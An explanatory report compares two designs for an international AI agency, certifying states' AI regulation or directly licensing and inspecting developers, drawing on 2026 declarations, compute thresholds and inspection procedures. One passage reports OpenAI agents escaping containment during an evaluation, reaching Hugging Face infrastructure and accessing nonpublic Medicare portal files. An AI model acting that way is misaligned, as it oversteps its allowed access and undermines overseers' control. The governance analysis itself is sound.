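# Certifying states or certifying AI developers: two designs for an international AI agency

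## Who an international AI agency would oversee: states or companies

An international AI agency is a body that governments would create, by treaty or through the United Nations, to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI models. No such agency exists. Most of its proponents want it to write safety standards and check compliance, but they disagree about whether it should oversee states or companies. In one design, the agency would audit each government's AI rules and how officials enforce them, while governments would continue to supervise their own companies. In the other, the agency would oversee companies directly by licensing them, testing their models or inspecting their data centres.

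*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models, those able to pose serious risks to public safety. In Lawfare, some of the people behind the term recalled introducing it in a July 2023 white paper. The dangers they had in mind included significant help with acquiring weapons of mass destruction, attacks on safety-critical software and models that evade human control. A *jurisdiction* is a state, or a union of states such as the EU, with its own law and regulators. Its *national regulator* is the authority that supervises AI companies under that law.

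A *licence* is permission that a company must hold before it trains or releases a model or runs a large data centre. Notification is weaker, because the company only has to tell the regulator what it is about to do. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University prefers notification. In a November 2026 paper, summarised in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, he argues that developers of models with serious cyber capability should confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access.

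In an *inspection*, outsiders examine a company's premises, systems or records themselves instead of relying on its word. *Certification* is a finding by an outside body that something meets an agreed standard. An agency could certify a model, a company or a whole country. In *jurisdictional certification*, an international body certifies a country by finding that its AI rules, and its enforcement of them, meet the standard. The International AI Organization (IAIO), which Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023, would work this way. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had used the same initials in 2018 for a different body. In *direct oversight*, the international body itself licenses, tests or inspects AI companies.

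### Duty, examination and punishment

Proposals for an international AI agency have to decide separately whether states or companies bear the legal duty, which of them the agency examines, and which of them faces the consequences when something goes wrong.

Duty is the most confusing of these because it usually exists at two levels. A treaty ordinarily binds the states that ratify it, while a company's obligations come from national law. So even a treaty about companies tends to work by obliging each state to pass a law. The company then has a duty to its regulator to carry out a safety test, and the state has a duty to other states to require the test by law and have an authority enforce it.

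Auditors of a state would read its statutes and enforcement records and interview its regulators, while inspectors of a company would need its test logs and access to the model. The penalty for a state would be losing a certificate or a trading privilege, and for a company it would be a fine or the loss of a licence.

The party that signs an agreement, the party that is inspected and the party that answers for a violation need not be the same. Under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, states sign the agreements, inspectors visit individual plants, and the state faces the diplomatic consequences of a violation. A call for "an IAEA for AI" therefore does not specify whether the agency would oversee states or companies. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley quoted by UNB, wants developers to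 prove that a model is safe before they may sell it, as makers of medicines must. That puts a duty on companies, but his model for UN oversight is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates safety standards among national regulators. One could fairly classify his proposal as oversight of either states or companies.

An agency might also examine very few states or companies. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, argues for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build the capacity to regulate. The agency would not license every model.

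To see how the two main designs differ, suppose the law requires every frontier developer to test, before release, whether a new model can break into computer networks on its own. A company releases a model without running the test.

Under jurisdictional certification, the international agency does nothing at first and may not even know about the violation. The national regulator of the company's *home state*, where the company has its legal seat, handles the case. If that regulator notices the missed test, fines the company and makes it run the test, the agency has no complaint, since certification is meant to ensure that regulators catch violations. The agency comes in when the regulator misses the violation or lets it pass. Its auditors might find the lapse months later in a sample of files, or another government might report it. They would ask the home state to repair its enforcement,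 and a state that refused could lose its certificate. Some versions add *conditional market access*, under which certified jurisdictions trade AI products, or inputs such as chips, only with one another. Losing the certificate would then affect every AI company in the country, including those that had run all their tests.

Under direct oversight, a company must submit its test results to the agency, so the agency can spot a missing test when the results are due. It can then refuse or withdraw the company's licence, send inspectors, or run the test itself. The home state need not have done anything wrong, and other companies are unaffected. But the agency has no police force, so if the company keeps its model online despite the ruling, a state has to order the servers shut down. That would most likely be the home state or one where the company has data centres.

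States can act quickly when they want to. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. The result was crude, and it raised doubts about the evidence behind the order and how the order could be reviewed. Still, no international body has comparable power over a developer today.

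### The September call and the October letter

Heads of government took up the idea of an agency in September 2026, after several months of security incidents. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the US developer OpenAI escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on a Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened in testing, before customers had the systems. A licence that an agency required only for release would therefore have prevented neither incident.

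On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries by the count in the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included Finland's president and prime minister, Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, an agency built by the signatories alone would have few such companies to inspect and few regulators that oversee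 one.

The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call is not binding and, as Hindustan Times observed, does not create an agency or define the thresholds.

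The leaders do not say whom the institution would verify. Their wording could equally describe an agency that tests models itself, one that audits governments, or one that supplies methods to the independent evaluators whom companies would let in. The institution would convene only states. The leaders are a little clearer about who would have a duty, since they address their request for testing to companies. But a company cannot make anything mandatory for itself, and the leaders name no law or treaty that would make testing mandatory. They also propose no punishments.

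The leaders' wording leaves this open, and readers have interpreted it differently. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a Swiss news report, describes an institution that sets binding standards and carries out checks, which is more than the leaders wrote. Støre himself compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, but that comparison fits more than one design, for the reason already given. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and urged member states to explore the institution. His statement, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports it, repeats the leaders' formula almost word for word, so it is ambiguous in the same way.

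Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole approach is too slow because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. In remarks carried by cash.ch, he said politicians are losing control of the firms and mistake this for losing control of a technology. He said the EU and the US government could already enforce European legislation and laws against computer attacks. He expects that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible conduct. That route needs no new agency, but it depends on the two governments' willingness to prosecute leading firms, including their own.

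About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request in an open letter of 13 October 2026. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, summarises the letter. Concerned about models with advanced cyber capabilities, the scientists want an international body to set industry-wide containment standards (rules for keeping a model inside its test environment) and maintain a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. They say developers should at first air-gap frontier models (cut them off from external networks) and accept independent oversight. Organisations that build or test such models should adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work towards a formal regime. The scientists consider voluntary commitments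 insufficient. Reuters reported the letter alongside a recent White House accord in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted voluntary safety measures that have no formal enforcement.

Here the duty clearly falls on the organisations that build or test models. It is less clear who would examine them. "Independent oversight" could come from the new body's own inspectors, a national regulator or private evaluators. In the Reuters account, the body has two tasks, standards and a registry, and neither requires it to enter a laboratory. But someone must report incidents to the registry, and it matters whether that is the company, which may prefer to keep quiet, or its government. The account mentions no penalty. Not every official agrees that existing law leaves a gap. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was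 sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

### Talks up to early December 2026

Governments have taken several further steps since the call, but none has settled whom an agency would check. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as the example for technical standards and the IAEA as the example for verification. Because countries do not trust one another, he would begin with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and with incident reporting across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. According to Biometric Update, such a convention would still have to resolve whether one jurisdiction would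 accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether an international body would hold enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

France and Britain, both missing in September, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which states and companies agreed at a meeting hosted by President Macron on 9 November. The Dutch government lists nine states, including Japan and Britain, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. On either count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

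The Paris text defines responsibilities more clearly than the September call and keeps nearly all of them at national level. The signatories commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. National authorities and outside evaluators therefore examine the companies, but nobody examines the national authorities. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* reports that the French presidency's communiqué contains neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime, and the French safety group CeSIA told the press that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different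 approaches to monitoring models. Her position would be hard to reconcile with a single international licence, but it could be compatible with certification, provided that the common standard allowed different national methods.

The UN General Assembly plans an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build political support for the next session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The Dialogue is open to all 193 member states and held its first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for independent verification in place of self-reporting. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes this as the demand that industry has resisted most consistently. In September 2025, the Global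 Call for AI Red Lines asked governments for binding limits by the end of 2026 and an independent body to enforce them. Four months before that deadline, governments had agreed to neither.

The United States and China have started their own talks on AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced after a summit in Washington in late September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the next exchange in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. The two sides also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping again, Bessent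 said that the talks there would advance the dialogue, with shared practices for testing advanced models and a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes that agreement. It is unclear whether the governments count Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised.

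Nothing the two governments have announced would let either of them, or a third party, examine the other's regulators or companies. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Either kind of agency would need American consent to audit the US government's enforcement or enter a US developer's premises, and judging by that statement, the United States would not give it.

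## How certifying a state's AI regulation would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the IAIO would certify a jurisdiction. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and the authors note that the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

### From a common standard to a certificate

Before the IAIO existed, countries with leading AI industries would set up regulators at home, then help other countries build similar ones by sharing technical information and exchanging experts. Meanwhile, governments and civil society would try to agree on minimum rules. Once founded, the IAIO would work with national regulators to turn these rules into a standard, in close contact with companies and academics. The standard would set requirements for data centres, AI companies and the jurisdictions that supervise them.

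Each state would then put the standard into its own law, using any legal mechanism it chose as long as the result met the standard. Trager and colleagues think this flexibility would preserve sovereignty and keep the scheme practical. However, it would also make assessment harder, because assessors would have to decide whether quite different statutes achieve the same thing.

The assessors would read the law to see whether the state had adopted the standard, and then judge whether the state could reliably enforce it. The proposed model for this judgement is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' defences against money laundering and rates them on eleven defined outcomes. The proposal does not list the outcomes for AI, but one might be that the regulator learns of every large training run before it starts. Assessors could test that by comparing licence applications with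 what data centres report about their customers.

A state that passed would receive a certificate, and conditional market access would make the certificate worth having. The authors believe the IAIO would not need special powers under a treaty, because the incentive to get certified would come from trade.

To keep the certificate, a state would have to stay in full compliance as the standard changed. The proposal sets no interval between reviews, no period for repairing a fault, and no grade between certified and uncertified. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, has a "grey" and a "black" list for countries with weak controls. Without similar grades, the IAIO could only respond to a lapse of any size by withdrawing the certificate, and its assessors would probably hesitate to do so.

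### Three national licences

The certification procedure would work with many different standards. Trager and colleagues sketch one that would require each certified state's national regulator to license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres where training takes place.

The model licence covers the development and release of any model whose training takes more than a set number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. One proposed threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Before building such a model, a company would tell the regulator how it planned to train the model and what data and hardware it would use. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the training ran on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would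 regulate access to the model, for instance by requiring protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

The company licence is for firms that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, which the proposal does not specify. An applicant would have to follow guidance on sharing models, show that its systems are secure and document its past compliance. A company with a bad record could therefore lose the right to train any large model, even if its next one looked harmless.

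The data-centre licence would apply above a certain capacity, for example more than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. Operators could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects. They would have to account for the chips they buy, defend the models on their machines against attackers, and report when customers train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses. The regulator could then compare an operator's report with what the developer declared. Operators that broke the rules would face penalties and could lose their licence. Under the proposal, legislators would also make companies liable for irresponsible development and release.

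The two numerical examples fit together fairly well. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, a reasonable assumption for a good chip of 2023. A thousand such chips would perform 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A smaller centre would need longer to train a model that requires a licence. A developer could try to evade the rule by splitting a run among several small centres, so the authors suggest that regulators also consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

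### The compute threshold since 2023

The example of 10^24 FLOP is now far below the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act presumes a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and that a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Based on third-party estimates of training compute, the paper finds no developer at or above California's threshold in its twenty jurisdictions, which do not include the United States or China. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. By California's definition, a frontier training run takes at least 100 times the compute in the 2023 example. On the same assumption about chips, 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to complete such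 a run, and a developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000.

No fixed compute threshold will stay appropriate for long, and compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A regulator that kept the threshold at 10^24 FLOP would spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it as training runs grow. But progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it. If better algorithms make training ten times more efficient, a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25, and a regulator that had raised its threshold to 10^26 to match the largest runs would miss the model.

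Trager and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the threshold would need adjusting over time. They also saw that setting it well might require knowledge of the best current algorithms, which companies and their governments prefer to keep secret. Regulators could partly work around this secrecy by estimating how efficient the algorithms are from how much compute went into a model and how the model scores on standard tests.

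Each change to the IAIO's figure complicates certification, because every certified state then has to revise its own figure and assessors have to check that it did. A state that writes the figure into a statute needs a vote in parliament each time. It would be quicker for the statute to let the regulator set the figure, or to refer to whatever figure the IAIO currently publishes. The authors want national rules that can follow the standard quickly, and states that want a certificate would have good reason to draft their laws this way. Otherwise the IAIO would have to choose between certifying states under an outdated rule and withdrawing certificates from states that comply in every other respect but have slow legislatures.

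### Civilian AI and control of the organisation

The IAIO would deal only with civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except what is built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They chose this limit partly because private companies were doing most frontier development. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Rules for industry also looked achievable soon, whereas arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They hoped that methods tested on companies might later help with military systems.

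The boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear than the definition suggests. The report says elsewhere that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used. If an army adopted a private company's model, the model would be civilian by the definition but military in use. A government that dislikes the standard could also avoid it by bringing a project under its own direct authority.

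The proposal leaves open what kind of body the IAIO should be. It could be a UN agency, like the International Civil Aviation Organization; an independent non-profit, like ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names; or a public-private partnership, like the vaccine alliance Gavi, in which governments share control with companies and charities. A UN agency would have the broadest legitimacy. But the permanent members of the Security Council have diverging interests in AI, whereas they all want to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A private body could start sooner and revise its standards faster, but it would have to win acceptance around the world. The proposal's summary describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit, which suggests a preference for that form.

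They also suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. The model is the IAEA, whose outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. As other countries caught up in AI, the seats would pass to them. The board would also include states without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. Reserved seats may be necessary to persuade the United States and China to take part. But the seats would also give both governments a say in running the body that assesses them. The authors do not explain how that body would withstand pressure from a board member whose certificate was in doubt.

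In 2023 the authors hoped that a global summit could start the process and that states would agree on the structure within six months. They pointed out that governments had negotiated the 1944 convention on civil aviation in about a month. As of 2026, the IAIO is still a proposal.

### A regulator with six technical staff

The assessors' judgement would matter most when a state has a sound law but may lack the staff to enforce it. In an invented example, a state of twelve million people applies for certification. It has one AI developer and nine data centres with more than 1,000 chips each. Its new statute contains all three licences, heavy fines and a power to halt a training run, and the assessors find no gap in it. But the regulator employs forty people, six of them with technical training.

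Whether six people are enough depends on the workload. Suppose the regulator expects three model applications a year, each taking 24 person-weeks of technical work. It also inspects nine data centres, at six person-weeks each, and reviews the developer's company licence, which takes ten. The total is 136 person-weeks. Six people who each work 42 weeks a year supply 252, so the regulator appears to have more than enough staff.

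The assessors then check which work each of the regulator's staff can do. Four of the six are security specialists who can inspect a data centre but cannot judge tests of a frontier model or check the records of a training run. The other two supply 84 person-weeks for model applications that need 72. If one of them leaves for a job in industry, the regulator has 42 person-weeks left, too few to finish two of the three applications. The assessors also cannot rely on the regulator's past performance, because the law is new and the regulator has never refused a licence or fined anyone.

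Assessors could give the regulator's two specialists the records of a completed training run and ask them to establish whether it used the declared hardware. They could also ask whether the regulator has contracts with outside evaluators, whom the 2023 design allows to assess models. If the specialists pass and the contracts exist, certification would be reasonable. If the regulator relies entirely on two people, other states would be trusting a system that could stop working if one of them resigned.

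Refusing certification would be harsh, because it could shut the developer out of foreign markets even though the developer had broken no rule. It would be more sensible to certify the state for one year, on condition that the regulator hires more specialists and signs the contracts. Trager and colleagues describe no provisional certificate, so the IAIO would have to create one. As an alternative, they suggest that the state could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf. In either case, the state should have to report the loss of key staff between reviews, because the IAIO could not detect that loss by reading the statute.

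### Could today's regimes pass?

The 2023 design rests on the expectation that leading AI states would regulate at home first, probably through licensing "or a close substitute" combined with liability. An August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues allows a rough check of domestic rules outside the two leading states. They looked at jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. In each, they searched for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

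The jurisdictions mostly regulate the same subjects. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and an assessor would find no common definition of general-purpose AI. Seventeen jurisdictions define it or something close to it, fifteen of them by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger such as training compute. Three-quarters of the binding instruments contain no definition.

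Rules against the same danger, such as loss of control over AI, differ just as much. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, while the Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. An IAIO that let states choose their own methods would have to decide whether any of these rules are equivalent, without a shared threshold for comparing them.

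Testing requirements are common but weak. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of which are binding. Two of the six impose a duty on model developers, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU's duty, but the detailed count includes South Korea's. Ninety of the provisions involve self-assessment, and most of those that require safety tests do not specify what counts as failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

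The EU would therefore be the strongest candidate, because it has binding rules, backed by fines, in all four areas. But the AI Act does not require developers to use outside testers, and it requires them to report serious incidents with the most capable models "without undue delay" without setting a deadline. South Korea has binding duties for developers, but its AI legislation has no incident-reporting channel. Its government was consulting on a draft notification that might fill part of this gap.

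Britain is almost the reverse of the invented state. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. Britain might do well on technical skill but fail on the law. Japan would be harder to assess because it relies on guidance. A Japanese expert told the researchers that those who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". If that is true, assessors who read only statutes would underrate Japan. They would need evidence of how companies behave to check whether it is.

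This evidence only partly predicts how certification would go. The researchers recorded regulators' formal powers, not their staff, budgets or skills, so they could not have spotted the problem with the six technical staff. They also built their framework partly from the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers it best. For the legal half of the examination, however, it is fairly clear that only the EU and perhaps South Korea, of these jurisdictions, could show an IAIO the kind of binding duties on developers that the 2023 design assumes.

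### Tier ratings of 24 countries

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) comes closer to rating states. It covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. The researchers graded each country on 22 indicators, from tier S at the top to tier D. They used a checklist of 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents.

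Like the IAIO's assessors, the researchers separated written rules from enforcement. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record, since 2024, of its authorities receiving or handling a specific incident. Six of the 24 countries reached tier A or S for incident reporting, compared with five for control over deployment, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw a system, and 16 for setting technical standards. As in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, governments have made more progress in writing standards than in acting on them.

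Some of the criteria are too lenient for certification. A country can earn tier A for independent verification with a voluntary evaluation scheme and a single published finding, even if no developer has to take part. The indicator for organisation and resources covers whether there is a permanent body or dedicated position and whether the government has published a dedicated budget, but not the size of that budget or the number of engineers the regulator employs. One official in a dedicated position would satisfy the first requirement, so the invented state's six specialists would raise no concern.

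The World Internet Conference says that the exercise does not judge or rank any country's capacity, and it calculates no overall scores. It still usefully tests one part of certification, because it shows that researchers can turn vague questions about governance into facts that others can check. It does not test the whole procedure, since no government applied, opened its files or agreed to the standard, and there is no pass mark. The researchers used only public information and recorded "No" when they found no evidence, while warning that the arrangement might exist anyway. An IAIO could put the burden of proof on the applicant. It would also need stricter rules on independence, since employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to a report that assessed China.

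### Later views and objections

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the 2023 report with eleven others, also co-led the work on the World Internet Conference's report. The conference report's recommendations are more cautious than the IAIO proposal. Countries would begin by comparing evaluation methods and running joint tests, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". International organisations would make existing rules work together while allowing different systems of governance to coexist, but nobody would certify states. Ó hÉigeartaigh's role does not show that he has given up the earlier idea, because the conference report expressly does not represent any individual contributor's position.

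Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. His argument concerns international AI governance in general, but it also applies to the IAIO. The 2023 design partly avoids this objection, since a small group of states could start it and use access to their markets to attract others. But a group without the United States would have to restrict imports of American AI that its own companies depend on, and it might well decide not to.

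The other argument comes from Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a British policy institute. They think meaningful global coordination will remain blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do, great powers compete and international institutions lack enforcement power. The point about data is a serious one for certification, because an auditor of regulators learns about models second-hand. If a regulator knows only what companies choose to disclose, the auditor can learn no more than that from it. Wilkinson and colleagues expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If they are right, an existing organisation would be a more promising auditor of states than a new IAIO.

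## How licensing or inspecting AI companies directly would work

Direct oversight has no standard proposal comparable to the IAIO. The published designs range from one paragraph by OpenAI to a draft treaty of fifteen articles, and most cover only part of what an agency would have to do. A full procedure would start with a trigger, such as a certain amount of compute, that brings a model under the agency's rules. The developer would register the model and give the agency access to it. The agency would then test the model and decide whether the developer may go ahead. The developer would also need a way to appeal, and the agency would need a way to withdraw its permission later. At each step, the agency would need cooperation from both the developer and its home state.

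The draft treaty is the best guide to the early steps because it contains procedures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would sign first, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the scheme. The treaty would ban the largest models and set up something close to a licence for medium-sized ones.

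### Finding the models that need permission

An agency could select models by the compute used to train them or by what they can do. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take beforehand, so a compute threshold lets the agency intervene before the model exists. Capability measures danger more directly, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict it before training. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, nevertheless chose capability in his July 2026 plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks. A developer could only be sure that a model qualified by testing it, and by then at least an early version would already be running inside the company.

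Scher and colleagues would regulate training runs according to how much compute they use. Developers could carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP freely, would need approval between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not go above 10^24 without a special exemption, for example for medical technology. The ban would begin at the figure Trager and colleagues gave as an example of when a company should need a licence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it.

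An honest company could easily register by providing an estimate of the compute, along with its training code and data, which its government would pass on to the technical body under the MIRI draft. A company that intended to cheat would not register, so the agency would need the state to find hidden chips. The draft gives each state 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. The state would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

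The limit of 16 chips follows from the compute thresholds. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A developer with a cluster just under the limit could therefore evade the approval requirement, but could hardly train a banned model in secret. The drawback is that small clusters are hard to find. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could locate one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100, let alone 16, would be quite difficult.

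Better algorithms would gradually weaken any such limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP could produce what now takes 10^24. They propose also restricting research on more efficient training methods, and interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers to help detect violations. This would give the agency a say in what scientists may study, a much greater power than licensing training runs.

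### Access, tests and the decision

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors representing the United States and China would both be at the training site to check that the code used only approved techniques. Both would have to agree in writing before the training run could start, and either could demand changes. They could not take away data or storage devices. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour.

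The company would have to open its building and systems to inspectors. The state would have to admit the inspectors to the country, give them a legal right of entry and enforce that right if the company refused. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours.

They also provide for challenge inspections, which a state could request at short notice if it suspected another of cheating. An Executive Council would have to approve each one. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so on the wording of that article either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft also commits the two governments to checking each other with their own intelligence services.

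Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowing how such weapons are made, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Hassabis proposes that US federal agencies and the US National Labs help with tests that bear on national security. An international agency would have no such laboratories, so it would have to borrow experts with security clearances from its members or let a member state run the tests and report the results. In the second case, the agency would be relying on a government's word, which direct oversight is supposed to make unnecessary.

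After the tests, the agency could approve a model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could limit how widely a company deploys a system and set the level of security around it. The US government has already reached a similar compromise with OpenAI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at launch only to partners vetted by the government, then released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. If a model is good at breaking into computer networks, an agency could likewise allow only people who defend networks to use it at first.

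### Appeal and withdrawal

The designs offer much less to a company that thinks the agency made a mistake. OpenAI's proposal and the Hassabis plan do not mention appeals. The MIRI treaty has a dispute procedure, but only for states. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state would have five days to respond to an inquiry, and the Executive Council could arbitrate. A developer refused permission would have to persuade its government to take up the case.

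International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts, so a developer could have no way to challenge the agency's decisions unless the treaty created a tribunal open to companies. The tribunal would also have to rule quickly. If a developer won its case after six months, its competitors might already have released better models.

Withdrawing permission is straightforward if the model runs only on the developer's servers. The company can switch it off, or the state can order the data centre to do so. But the company would lose money by switching it off, so it might delay. A commenter on ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction from AI, suggested that the regulator should therefore control the off switch, and that companies should be able to sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. Letting companies sue would be fairer to them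 than shutting models down without compensation, but it might make the regulator hesitate too.

If the developer has published the model's weights, no one can withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy. For these open models, the agency would have to do all its work before release, though it could still punish the developer afterwards.

### Where the agency would get its authority

Only states can make an international agency's decisions binding on companies within their borders, so each proposal needs an account of how states would do this. OpenAI gave little detail in its 2023 text. It proposed that "any effort" above a threshold of capability or compute be subject to the international authority, which would presumably include a government's own project. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules at first, and individual countries could then implement them. OpenAI did not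 explain whether the authority would eventually act under a treaty, under national laws or with the companies' consent. It was clearer about the authority's limits, saying that models below the threshold should need no licence or audit and that countries should decide for themselves what an AI may say.

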